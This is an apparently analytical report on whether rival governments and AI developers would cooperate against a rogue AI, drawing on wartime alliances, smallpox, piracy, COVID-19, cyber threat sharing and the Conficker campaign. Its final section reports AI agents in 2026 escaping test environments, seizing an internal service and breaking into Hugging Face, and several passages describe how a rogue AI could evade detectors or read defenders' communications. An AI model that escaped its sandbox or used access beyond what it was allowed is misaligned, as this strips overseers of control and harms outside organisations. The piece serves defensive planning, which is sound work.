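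None of these experiments had agents serving rival companies or states against a common enemy that fights back. In the games of Huynh and colleagues, the catastrophe is a random event, and the agents could not talk to each other. The researchers tested each condition only ten times and chose models suited to running many agents at once, so stronger systems may behave differently. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) comes closer to including an enemy, with a "threat agent" that takes 25 units of a shared resource every month and threatens to destroy the rest if anyone resists. But its instructions forbid it to negotiate, so it cannot offer one of the other agents a separate deal, as a rogue AI might.

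## What history shows about rivals facing a shared threat

A real enemy can negotiate, unlike the threat agent in that experiment. In the summer of 1939 Britain, France and the Soviet Union were discussing an alliance against Hitler when he offered Stalin a separate deal, and Stalin accepted. Two years later Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and within three weeks Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to the kind of pact they had failed to reach in four months of talks in 1939.

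Historical cases show how danger affects rivalry better than games between language models do, because the governments involved had real secrets and a great deal to lose. Danger often brought rivals together, but it did so late, and they still hid a lot from each other. That delay and secrecy matter most when applying these cases to a rogue AI.

### The failed talks of 1939

Germany's occupation of Prague in March 1939 convinced many people in London and Paris that Hitler would keep expanding. On 17 April the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, proposed a three-way alliance with binding promises of military help. France sent back a draft so one-sided that Litvinov called it humiliating. Britain took three weeks to reply, and asked only for a Soviet declaration promising support if helping Poland drew Britain and France into war.

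Each side suspected the other of wanting it to do the fighting. Stalin had said in March that he would not pull other countries' chestnuts out of the fire. The same month, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, confessed in a letter to his sister to "the most profound mistrust of Russia" and doubted that its army could keep up an offensive, according to the Presidential Library's *1939*, a Russian account. The governments also disagreed about the danger, as Britain and France still hoped to avoid a war while the Soviet leadership thought one almost certain.

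Much of the argument was about countries that were not part of the talks. Soviet negotiators feared a German attack through Latvia and Estonia and wanted the alliance to cover them. Britain was reluctant to guarantee states that had not asked for it, and worried that a Soviet move in the Baltic could drag it into war. Britain gave way on the Baltic states in July. The harder problem was that the Soviet Union had no border with Germany, so the Red Army could reach the Germans only through Poland or Romania. Poland feared Soviet troops about as much as German ones and refused to let them in. A joint response to a rogue AI could fail in the same way if the AI's copies were running in a third country whose government would not let American or Chinese investigators into its networks.

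The British and French military missions travelled to Russia on a slow merchant ship and began talks on 12 August. The head of the British mission, Admiral Drax, had no written authority to negotiate. Germany moved faster. According to *Analytical List of Documents*, a guide to German diplomatic papers, the German foreign minister offered on 16 August to come to Moscow any time after the 18th with full powers from Hitler. He signed a pact there a week later. The United Press Association's *Farewells in Moscow* reported the official Soviet explanation that the talks had failed because Soviet troops could not cross Poland. That explanation left out the secret part of the pact, which gave Stalin a free hand in much of eastern Europe.

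Historians still dispute who was to blame for the failure of the 1939 alliance talks between Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Hucker's *Public Opinion, the Press, and the Failed Anglo-Franco-Soviet Negotiations of 1939* cites P.M.H. Bell as representing the view that the talks could never have succeeded, because Stalin always demanded more than Britain would concede. Hucker thinks the two sides came close to an agreement. British and French newspapers largely supported an alliance from mid-April to early June, which gave ministers room to make concessions. But Soviet officials read the same newspapers, concluded that the public would force the British and French governments to give in, and asked for more. From mid-June, Western opinion turned against the Soviets.

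If Hucker is right, visible fear can lead an ally to demand more in return for its help. China might demand that an American government under public pressure to stop a rogue AI lift controls on advanced chips before China would help.

### Warnings that Stalin ignored

In the spring of 1941, British codebreakers learned from German messages that armoured divisions were moving towards the Soviet frontier. Prime Minister Winston Churchill wrote Stalin a short warning, which reached the Soviet government on 19 April. To protect the codebreakers, he said the information came from a trusted agent.

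Stalin had reason to doubt Churchill's warning of a German invasion. Britain was losing the war and wanted the Soviet Union to join in, so it might have sent such a warning whether or not it was true. Suppose Stalin thought an invasion was 20% likely, and believed that Britain was certain to warn him if one was coming and 80% likely to warn him even if not. The warning should have raised his estimate only to about 24%. If Churchill had sent the decoded German messages themselves, and Stalin had thought there was only a 5% chance that Britain would forge them if no invasion was coming, his estimate should have risen to about 83%. But if the messages had leaked, the Germans would have changed their codes. A company warning a competitor about a rogue AI would also have to choose between a warning that is easy to doubt and evidence that could expose how it was obtained.

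Stalin also dismissed warnings from his own spies in Berlin and Tokyo, so the hidden source was only part of the problem. German officials spread stories that the troops were a bluff, or that Hitler would make demands before attacking. In May Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland on his own peace mission, and Stalin suspected that Britain was arranging a separate peace. On 14 June, eight days before Germany invaded, the Soviet news agency publicly dismissed the rumours of war.

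Churchill promised help in a broadcast that evening. On 12 July the two governments agreed to assist each other and not to make a separate peace, and the first British supply convoy reached northern Russia at the end of August. The disputes over wording from 1939 no longer delayed an agreement. This was partly because Churchill had wanted a Soviet alliance even then, but the invasion had also removed Stalin's alternative of a deal with Germany. By the end of the year Germany had captured roughly three million Soviet soldiers.

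The allies continued to hide things from each other. Britain passed on some of what it learned from German messages but disguised the source. The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb without telling Stalin, who learned about it from his spies. Even so, neither side made a separate peace, and the alliance lasted until Germany was beaten.

Within about two years of winning the Second World War, the former allies were in the Cold War. A British official paper, The National Archives' *Soviet Striving for Security*, traced many of the Kremlin's suspicions to a sincere and very old fear of invasion, which four years of fighting on the same side had not removed.

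### China's united front

China's Nationalist government and its Communist rebels had been fighting a civil war for four years when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, is said to have called the Japanese a disease of the skin and the Communists a disease of the heart, and he chose to defeat the Communists first.

In 1935 the Communists publicly proposed a common front against Japan, but Chiang kept fighting them. In December 1936 two of his generals kidnapped him in Xi'an and released him two weeks later, after he agreed to stop the civil war. It took this mutiny to produce a truce, more than five years after Japan seized Manchuria. The two parties made their front official only after Japan launched a full invasion in 1937.

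The front worked more like a non-aggression pact than an alliance, since each army kept its own commanders and mostly fought separately. Japan also made a separate deal with Wang Jingwei, one of the most senior Nationalists, who defected in 1938 and later headed a government under Japanese control.

Meanwhile the Communists were gaining strength relative to the Nationalists. By their own count, their forces grew from fewer than 100,000 soldiers in 1937 to about half a million in 1940, with many recruited in areas that the Nationalists had lost to Japan. In January 1941 some 80,000 Nationalist troops surrounded about 9,000 soldiers of the Communist New Fourth Army in Anhui province. Around 7,000 of the 9,000 died, were captured or went missing. Each party blamed the other, and real cooperation ended, although Japan occupied much of eastern China for another four and a half years. Full-scale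 civil war resumed in 1946.

The wartime alliance between China's Nationalists and Communists is the best evidence for the view that rivalry divides the defenders. Both parties wanted Japan out of China, and the foreign threat could hardly have been plainer. But each expected to fight the other for the whole country afterwards, so every soldier one side gained was a future danger to the other. By contrast, Britain and the Soviet Union had a continent between them and could put off thinking about the post-war balance of power.

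Washington and Beijing could behave like Stalin and Churchill or like the two Chinese parties, depending partly on what they think would happen to the loser of their AI race. If they expect the winner to dominate the world permanently, their situation is closer to the Chinese case. They might call a truce while the rogue AI was advancing and turn on each other once it had stalled.

### Smallpox

Rivals cooperate more easily when no government is behind the threat. The United States and the Soviet Union helped to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*.

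The World Health Organization (WHO) named smallpox a priority at its first assembly in 1948, and *Re-assessing the Foundations* dates the first regional eradication campaign, in the Americas, to 1950. The WHO's director proposed a worldwide campaign in 1953, with little result. The Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed one again in 1958. *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* recounts his argument that eradication was possible and would benefit even countries that had already got rid of the disease. The Soviet Union was one of these countries, but travellers could still bring the virus back. The Soviet Union and Cuba donated vaccine to a common stock.

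The assembly adopted the programme in 1959, but for the next eight years the WHO received few staff and little money for it, according to *Smallpox Eradication*. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* reports that a malaria campaign was taking 20% or more of the WHO's funds. By 1966, that campaign's difficulties had persuaded the WHO's director that eradicating any disease was impossible.

The assembly still voted for an intensified programme, which began in 1967. President Lyndon Johnson supported work in West and Central Africa, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the global effort. The Soviet Union gave most of the donated vaccine, usually estimated at about 1.4 billion doses by the end of the programme. The Americans contributed mainly money and specialists. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977.

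The United States and the Soviet Union had already cooperated on a vaccine. Between 1956 and 1959, the American virologist Albert Sabin worked with Soviet colleagues on an oral polio vaccine. They tested it on 10 million Soviet children, and eventually 100 million people under 20 received it, according to *Vaccine Diplomacy*. Hotez (2017), in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, ranks vaccine research among the most productive contacts between the two countries.

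This cooperation required little trust. Neither country revealed a military secret by giving vaccine to India or sending doctors to Nigeria, and both gained prestige. Anyone could also easily check the vaccine by testing a batch.

However, the Soviet armed forces were secretly developing smallpox as a weapon at the same time. In 1971 ten people caught the disease in the Soviet port of Aralsk, and three died. The government did not report the outbreak to the WHO. Some later investigators blamed a weapons test on a nearby island, though others disagree. A government could similarly help hunt a rogue AI's copies while keeping one to study, and judging by the smallpox case, its partners might not find out for decades.

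### Somali pirates

In 2008 pirates from Somalia began to seize large merchant ships on one of the world's main trade routes. They took a freighter carrying 33 tanks in September and a Saudi supertanker in November. In June the UN Security Council, with the votes of China and Russia, had already allowed foreign navies to pursue pirates into Somali waters if Somalia's transitional government consented.

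By early 2009 the European Union, NATO and an American-led coalition all had ships in the area. China, India and Russia also sent warships but kept them under national command. Officers from most of these navies met regularly in Bahrain to avoid getting in each other's way, and the navies exchanged reports of pirate sightings over an unclassified computer network. From 2012 China, India and Japan coordinated their convoy timetables so that escorts for merchant ships were spread across different days.

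The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from ships' captains, counted these attacks by Somali pirates, including failed ones:

| Year | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 111 |
| 2009 | 217 |
| 2010 | 219 |
| 2011 | 237 |
| 2012 | 75 |
| 2013 | 15 |
| 2014 | 11 |
| 2015 | 0 |

The navies were not the only reason attacks fell. Attacks kept rising for three years after the navies arrived, as the pirates moved further out to sea. They then fell sharply while shipping companies were fitting barbed wire and hiring armed guards, and pirates are not known to have captured any ship with armed guards on board. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from owners protecting their own ships, which needs no cooperation between rivals. The equivalent against a rogue AI would be companies securing their own networks.

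Piracy also gives an example of misdirected force. In November 2008 an Indian warship sank a Thai fishing boat that pirates had captured, mistaking it for a pirate vessel. Most of the fishing crew were still on board, and only one of them is known to have survived. A rogue AI would also run mostly on other people's machines, so an attack on it could harm their owners.

Cooperating against Somali pirates did little to improve relations between the countries. China's navy got its first long experience of operating far from home, and in 2017 China opened its first overseas military base in nearby Djibouti, to India's discomfort. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in 2014 over Ukraine. The navies had needed very little from each other to work together. They could share a pirate's position without revealing much about their own ships, and no country lost face by reporting a pirate,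 since none of the cooperating countries was to blame for the piracy.

### COVID-19

Reporting COVID-19 could hurt China, because an outbreak that began on its territory invited blame and threatened trade. After China concealed the SARS epidemic of 2003, governments had tightened the International Health Regulations, which required China to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. But the WHO's staff learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice the Wuhan health authorities had posted online.

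On 3 January 2020, China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the new virus without permission. Two days later, a team in Shanghai led by Zhang Yongzhen had the virus's full genome. Zhang let an Australian-based colleague post it online on 11 January without his government's approval, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". Within two days of the posting, the American company Moderna and US government scientists had used the genome to settle the design of their vaccine.

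An aligned AI system in Zhang's position would probably have kept the genome to itself if its principal had been the Chinese government. This supports the view that such systems inherit their principals' mistrust.

Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus spread between people. The WHO declared an international emergency ten days later, and many governments then did little for most of February. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 criticised both that delay and the earlier ones. Better warnings from China would have given other countries more time, though several wasted the time they had.

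Covid-19 worsened the rivalry between the United States and China. Officials in each country accused the other country of starting the pandemic, and in 2020 President Trump began to withdraw the United States from the WHO. When an international team visited Wuhan in early 2021, Chinese officials refused to give it the raw data on the earliest known patients.

Governments cooperated better against smallpox than against COVID-19, even though both viruses threatened everyone, so the nature of the threat does not explain the difference. Smallpox survived mainly in poor countries that were not rivals of either superpower. COVID-19 appeared first in China, which therefore had the best information and the strongest reason to hide it. If a rogue AI escaped from a leading laboratory, that laboratory and its government would be in much the same position as China.

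### How often allies keep their promises

Governments can try to settle such matters beforehand by treaty. Political scientists have counted how often states keep these promises when a war requires it, and their answers differ widely.

Early studies found that allies joined each other's wars only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and that some, such as neutrality pacts, do not require anyone to fight. After checking what each treaty required, they found that states had honoured 74.5% of their commitments.

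Berkemeier and Fuhrmann applied a similar method in 2018 to a longer period and found that allies honoured only 50% of their commitments. Storm's 2023 report for Norway's defence research institute, *Measuring alliance reliability*, helps explain the gap. Leeds and colleagues stopped at the end of the Second World War, while Berkemeier and Fuhrmann continued to 2003. For defence pacts alone, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found a rate of 41.18% over the whole period and 13.95% after 1945. Storm counts 59 tests of alliances before 1945 in their data and 43 from then on. These figures imply that allies honoured 36 of 59 defence commitments (61%) in the earlier period and 6 of 43 in the later one.

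Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the wars after 1945. Some of the rest probably comes from counting different kinds of promise. The 74.5% includes promises not to attack, which are easier to keep than promises to fight.

Allies may not have become much less reliable over time. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) found that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two centuries. Reliability was lower after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases accounted for the lower figure among those alliances.

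Storm also objects to how Berkemeier and Fuhrmann define help. In their data, an ally helps only if it takes part in the war, which means contributing at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100 people in battle. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, American warships escorted Taiwan's supply ships and the islands held out, but the data list this as a broken American promise. A count like this would also miss a warning or the closing of some accounts, which might be the most useful help against a rogue AI.

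The wars also test an unrepresentative set of alliances, because aggressors prefer to attack countries whose allies look unreliable. The alliances that work best may therefore never appear in the data. By Storm's calculation, wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 and only 19% of those active afterwards. NATO does not appear at all. It has invoked its mutual defence clause once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the data cover only wars between states, which excludes those attacks and would also exclude an attack by a rogue AI.

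Political scientists writing for IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, find that how reliable allies are depends more on the strategic situation and on opportunities to back out than on whether they are democracies. That is mildly encouraging for the United States and China, whose political systems will not converge soon.

But all these percentages describe governments that had chosen to sign alliance treaties with each other. The United States and China have no treaty that obliges either to help the other against a rogue AI. Judging by these figures, even if they signed one, there would be considerable doubt about whether help would come.

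### How closely the cases resemble a rogue AI

Six well-known cases cannot show how often rivals unite against a shared danger. People remember the Grand Alliance and the eradication of smallpox because they succeeded, and the talks of 1939 because their failure did so much harm. The malaria campaign, which also had support from many governments, gets less attention. The cases leave out dangers that rivals dealt with too quietly for historians to notice, and none involves an enemy that destroyed all the defenders.

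Britain and the Soviet Union failed to form an alliance against Hitler in 1939 but formed one in 1941. This comparison is more informative than the number of cases suggests, because the enemy was the same and the two rivals' ideologies and dislike of each other had hardly changed. By 1941 Hitler had attacked the Soviet Union, and that attack did more to bring them together than two years of evidence about his intentions.

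The threats differ from each other in ways that matter for a rogue AI:

| Threat | Could it make a deal with one rival? | Did it copy itself? | Time taken to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1939 | Yes | No | No alliance in the five months after Prague |
| Germany, 1941 | Yes | No | 20 days from invasion to agreement |
| Japan in China | Yes | No | Over five years from the loss of Manchuria to the truce |
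| Smallpox | No | Yes | Eight years from the first programme to the intensified one |
| Somali pirates | Only over ransoms | No | About six months from the UN resolution to joint patrols |
| COVID-19 | No | Yes | 11 days from the first notice to a public genome |

A rogue AI could both divide its opponents and multiply quickly. Hitler could do only the first, since he could not double his army overnight. A virus can do only the second, because it cannot offer a government a reason to ignore it. A rogue AI might also pass for one of the defenders, which none of these enemies could easily do.

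The largest difference between the historical cases and a rogue AI is how quickly rivals would have to act. Twenty days was very fast for two hostile governments in 1941, and they had that long because the Soviet Union could retreat across hundreds of miles of territory. A rogue AI that doubled its copies only once a day would have about a million times as many after 20 days, if it could find the machines. Computer worms such as Conficker, which infected millions of computers from late 2008, spread at closer to that speed, but they could not plan or bargain.

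Aligned AI systems might shorten some of the historical delays. They could have drafted the treaty texts in an afternoon, where British, French and Soviet diplomats took months in 1939, and the military missions would not have needed to travel by sea. But faster negotiation would not have given Admiral Drax the authority to sign an agreement or persuaded Poland to let the Red Army in.

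## How competing firms share cyber threat intelligence

Many companies authorise their security staff in advance to warn competitors about attacks, so a bank that finds a new virus in the morning can alert rival banks the same day without seeking approval. AI developers would need to give their staff similar authority to respond together to a rogue AI. There is disagreement over whether competitors share the information a joint defence needs or only what they lose little by revealing.

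### What companies exchange, and where

Threat intelligence is information that helps defenders recognise and stop an attack. The simplest kind is an indicator, such as the internet address of an attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Computers can check for thousands of indicators automatically, but attackers can change them easily. A description of an attacker's methods stays useful for longer. Details of an unrepaired flaw are the most sensitive, because anyone who learns of the flaw can exploit it.

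Companies often send indicators in a standard format called STIX, which lets the recipient's software act on them before anyone reads them. They mark written reports with colour labels that show how widely recipients may share the contents.

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, a model that the US government began to promote in 1998. A member reports an attack to the centre, which can remove the victim's name before warning the others. This works well for banks because they compete over loans and deposits, so they lose little by telling each other about a virus.

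Security companies have more to lose from sharing threat intelligence, because it is part of what they sell. Four of them, Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, founded the Cyber Threat Alliance in 2014 and addressed free-riding by requiring every member to contribute. An early version of the rule required 1,000 new malware samples a day from each member. This gave members an incentive to send whatever was easiest to collect, so the Alliance later began scoring contributions by usefulness.

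The US government runs its own exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies, federal agencies, local governments and foreign partners can join for free. They send indicators to CISA, which distributes them to the other participants in machine-readable form.

### Two models of sharing

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled firms that each choose how much to spend on security and benefit from part of what the others learn. They found that sharing leads each firm to spend less. The firms may end up more or less secure than before, but each can reach its old level of security at a lower cost. Without a further incentive, each firm does best by taking the others' information and withholding its own.

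In a simplified example with invented numbers, two firms each want 10 units of protection, and each can use half of the protection the other's spending produces.

1. If both share, each spends about 6.7 and gets the remaining 3.3 from the other.
2. If A stops sharing, B has to spend 10. A now gets 5 from B and needs to spend only 5 itself.
3. If both stop, each spends 10.

A therefore gains by breaking the agreement as long as B keeps it. The Cyber Threat Alliance's rule removes this incentive by letting A receive B's information only if A shares its own.

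*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds competition for customers. In its model, two firms sell rival products and choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share before they set prices. Better security attracts customers, but shared information may leak and do damage. Sharing is more valuable when the products are closer substitutes, partly because sharing softens price competition. Larger firms also benefit more from sharing. Security spending and sharing reinforce each other in this model, whereas sharing replaces spending in the earlier one.

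That result is encouraging for AI developers, which are large and sell similar products, but it depends on customers rewarding both firms for better security. If A warns B that its AI has escaped, A's customers may move to B, and A would lose sales because it shared the warning. Neither model includes an attacker that changes its methods in response to what the firms share.

### The campaign against Conficker

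The best-documented case of rivals cooperating against a spreading program is the campaign against Conficker, a worm that first appeared in November 2008. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reconstructs the campaign from interviews with 15 participants.

The Conficker worm entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. One security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. At one research institute's monitoring station, infection attempts rose overnight from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000.

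The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker can command remotely. Each machine calculated a list of 250 web addresses every day and tried to contact them for orders. The worm's author could send orders by registering just one of those addresses. But researchers worked out how the worm calculated its list, so they could predict the addresses and register them first.

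A few researchers began buying, one at a time, the internet addresses that the Conficker worm would try. In late January, Microsoft asked for help from Neustar, the company that ran addresses ending in .biz. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, waived its fees. The resulting Conficker Working Group came to include Symantec, McAfee, Kaspersky, Trend Micro and F-Secure, which sold competing antivirus products. When the group announced its existence on 12 February, it had already registered every address the worm would try over the next ten days.

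Many companies joined despite considerable reservations about helping their competitors. It was easier to start because many of the core members already knew and trusted each other from earlier campaigns. The group had to decide who would hold the data on infected machines, because a company with that data could use it to sell cleaning services. It chose the Georgia Institute of Technology as a neutral site, and some companies limited how others could use their contributions.

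The group got China's cooperation more easily than it had expected. The managers of China's .cn addresses, who had close ties to the government, agreed to block the worm's addresses soon after a public holiday ended. But they kept their own data on infected machines, and attempts to exchange data between China and the United States caused conflict within the group.

The worm's author responded with a new version, which researchers identified in late February. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 countries' address systems. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the organisations that ran those systems to help. Most agreed, but a few said their own laws did not allow it. In March, members also missed some of the older versions' addresses by mistake. The Rendon Group gives the number as two in one place and three in another. Despite the group's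 work, nearly a million machines upgraded to the new version.

On 1 April the group blocked the new addresses. A mistake that day would have done less harm than those in March, because each machine running the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses. About 1% of those machines would have tried a missed address on any given day, whereas machines running the older versions tried every address on their list.

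However, the new version could also pass updates from one infected machine to another. A week later the author used this route to install programs that sent spam and tried to sell fake antivirus software. No worse attack followed. Members mostly credited their own work for this, but the publicity may have scared the author off, or the author may never have planned anything bigger.

The group failed to clean the infected computers. At least five million remained infected, and members used phrases such as "absolute failure" to describe this part of the effort. To block the addresses, the group needed help from the operators of just over 100 address systems, but cleaning the computers required millions of owners to act. Many owners did not know that their computers were infected, or had pirated copies of Windows that were harder to update. Some internet providers would pay to clean their own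 customers' machines, but nobody would pay to clean the whole internet. The same weakest-link problem would make it hard to remove a rogue AI's copies.

As the group grew, its members trusted each other less. By late March its mailing list had at least 300 people, and some feared that the author of the Conficker worm was one of them. Members moved sensitive work to smaller groups, which lost track of each other's work. Several members were annoyed that US officials took their findings and shared little in return. One thought that Zeus, a different botnet, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

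I find the competitors' willingness to help in this case encouraging, but their speed less so. The group did not create its mailing list until 68 days after the worm appeared.

### Why the government's exchange shrank

Automated Indicator Sharing is a test of whether organisations keep contributing when there is no emergency. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures, in which the indicators include some defensive measures:

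| Year | Indicators shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 18 | 87 |

Most of the 93% fall in indicators between 2020 and 2022 happened because a single federal partner left the scheme, not because competitors abandoned it. The partner had been sharing about nine million indicators, and the total fell by 9.1 million in 2022, the year it left. The Record, quoting the inspector general's earlier report, gives the agency's reason as "unspecified security concerns".

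The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided. One private cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. An exchange that depends so heavily on one contributor could fail in a crisis if that contributor were attacked first or were the company from which the rogue AI had escaped.

The number of participants is a better measure of companies' interest. Participation from outside the federal government fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022, which the inspector general blamed on CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep contributors. The count understates the exchange's reach, since an industry centre counts as one participant but can pass indicators on to hundreds of members. Participants who spoke to the inspector general found the exchange useful, but only 10 of the 135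 contacted replied, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer.

Sharing more indicators would not necessarily improve protection. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress on the quality of the information it shared, even as the volume grew. A legal commentary on Mondaq also describes a review in which some government agencies shared indicators only within the government, or withheld them to protect ongoing operations. Intelligence agencies would face the same choice with a rogue AI, between warning companies quickly and watching the attacker for longer.

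### The 2015 Act and its expiry dates

Much of this sharing relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets companies monitor their networks and voluntarily exchange threat indicators with each other and the government, and it protects them from lawsuits when they follow its rules. It also keeps commercial information given to the government confidential and includes an antitrust exemption, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

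Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, and it lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the federal government shut down. Congress revived it, let it lapse again early in 2026, and then renewed it retroactively until 30 September. It is now in force until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to protect free speech, is an obstacle to a long renewal, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

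Industry groups say companies need this legal certainty to share quickly. The first lapse only weakly supports that claim, since Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the lapse appears to have had limited effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection, as it did, so a permanent expiry might change their behaviour more. Expiry could also harm new schemes such as Gold Eagle, a US Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and repair software flaws. Industry associations told Congress that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections.

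The Act would probably cover a warning that lists the servers a rogue AI is using, because it was written for that kind of technical information. It seems less certain to protect a report on how a company's model behaves or what it can do. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act.

### What AI developers share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

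- flaws that could let someone defeat a model's safeguards or compromise its security
- threats to the models, such as attempts to steal or manipulate them
- capabilities that could seriously harm the public.

The agreement gives competitors a channel that did not exist when Conficker appeared. But its categories fit an outsider attacking a model better than a model escaping from its own developer. The announcement described no minimum contribution like the Cyber Threat Alliance's, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer signed the agreement.

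In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which shares access to a model instead of information about it. Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access to launch partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model to find flaws in their own code before attackers did.

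Google competes directly with Anthropic, so the project is evidence that a developer will strengthen a rival's defences. Anthropic gave up less than it would have by handing over the model, because the partners could use Mythos without seeing its weights. Finding flaws is also a best-shot task, meaning that the result depends on the most successful single effort, so the companies that Anthropic left out can benefit too, but only after someone publishes a repair.

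Governments can interrupt such arrangements. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's strongest models. A foreign company that relies on those models to defend its network could lose them without breaking any agreement, and Anthropic could not promise to prevent this. This risk gives America's allies a reason to build their own defences and China another reason to doubt any American offer of help.

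AI companies were reportedly reluctant to share information with the White House in 2026. Whatever their motives, they have reason to be cautious, because a government that receives a warning can also restrict the sender's product, investigate the sender or become its customer. Members of the Conficker group disagreed about how much to involve the government, but they had less to fear from telling it what they knew because someone else had made the worm.

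### What a warning about a rogue AI would reveal

Microsoft could lead the campaign against the Conficker worm partly because it had already disclosed the flaw in Windows when it released the patch, and nobody thought it had written the worm. A developer whose own model has escaped is in a worse position, because making its warning more useful also means revealing more information it wants to keep private.

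| What the developer shares | How it helps other defenders | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of servers the rogue has used | They can block those servers until the rogue moves | That the developer knows of an attack |
| The rogue's methods of breaking in | They can repair the same weaknesses | Which of the developer's defences failed |
| Habits that distinguish the model from others | They can recognise it on new servers | Whose model it is, and perhaps how the developer trained it |
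| The weights | They can study copies and test ways to stop it | The developer's most valuable product |

The existing schemes are best at exchanging server addresses, which are what a rogue AI could change most easily. An industry centre can keep a bank's name out of a report because many banks suffer similar attacks, but a detailed description of an escaped model would reveal its sender if only one company had built that model.

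The Cyber Threat Alliance's daily sharing quota would help with the routine exchange of indicators, but not much with warnings about an escaped AI. A company can meet the quota without reporting an escape, and other members cannot punish its silence until they find out.

Conficker's defenders could also calculate where the worm would look for instructions next, because it followed a fixed procedure, and its human author needed weeks to release each new version. Defenders would probably lose both advantages against a rogue AI, which could choose its next server after seeing which ones they had blocked. If it could read their mailing list, as some members feared Conficker's author was doing, it could move before they acted.

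A neutral site could still limit how much a developer reveals when it warns competitors. The developer could place its detection tool there and let competitors submit suspicious files or records, and the tool would show only whether they matched the escaped model. The competitors would have to trust the results, and the developer would have to trust that competitors could not work out its secrets by submitting thousands of carefully chosen files. The site would also need better security than the laboratory the rogue escaped from, because a rogue with a copy of the tool could practise evading it until it no longer matched.

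## What developers and governments did when AI agents escaped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to decide how much to disclose about an attack by its own AI agents. During an internal test of their hacking skills, the agents had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, where developers store and share AI models and data. Within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

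These incidents are the closest there has been to a real test of whether rival developers warn and help each other. The agents were trying to complete tasks their developers had given them, so they were not fully rogue. But nobody had authorised the break-ins, and the developers faced some of the choices they would face if a rogue AI escaped.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI could have known about the danger weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in a training run had gained unauthorised internet access by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing an internal service. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

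The service crashed on 4 July. The next day responders found that the agents had taken control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Some OpenAI staff had seen agents sending each other messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how much this mattered. Communication therefore failed within OpenAI before the question of warning other companies arose.

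Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

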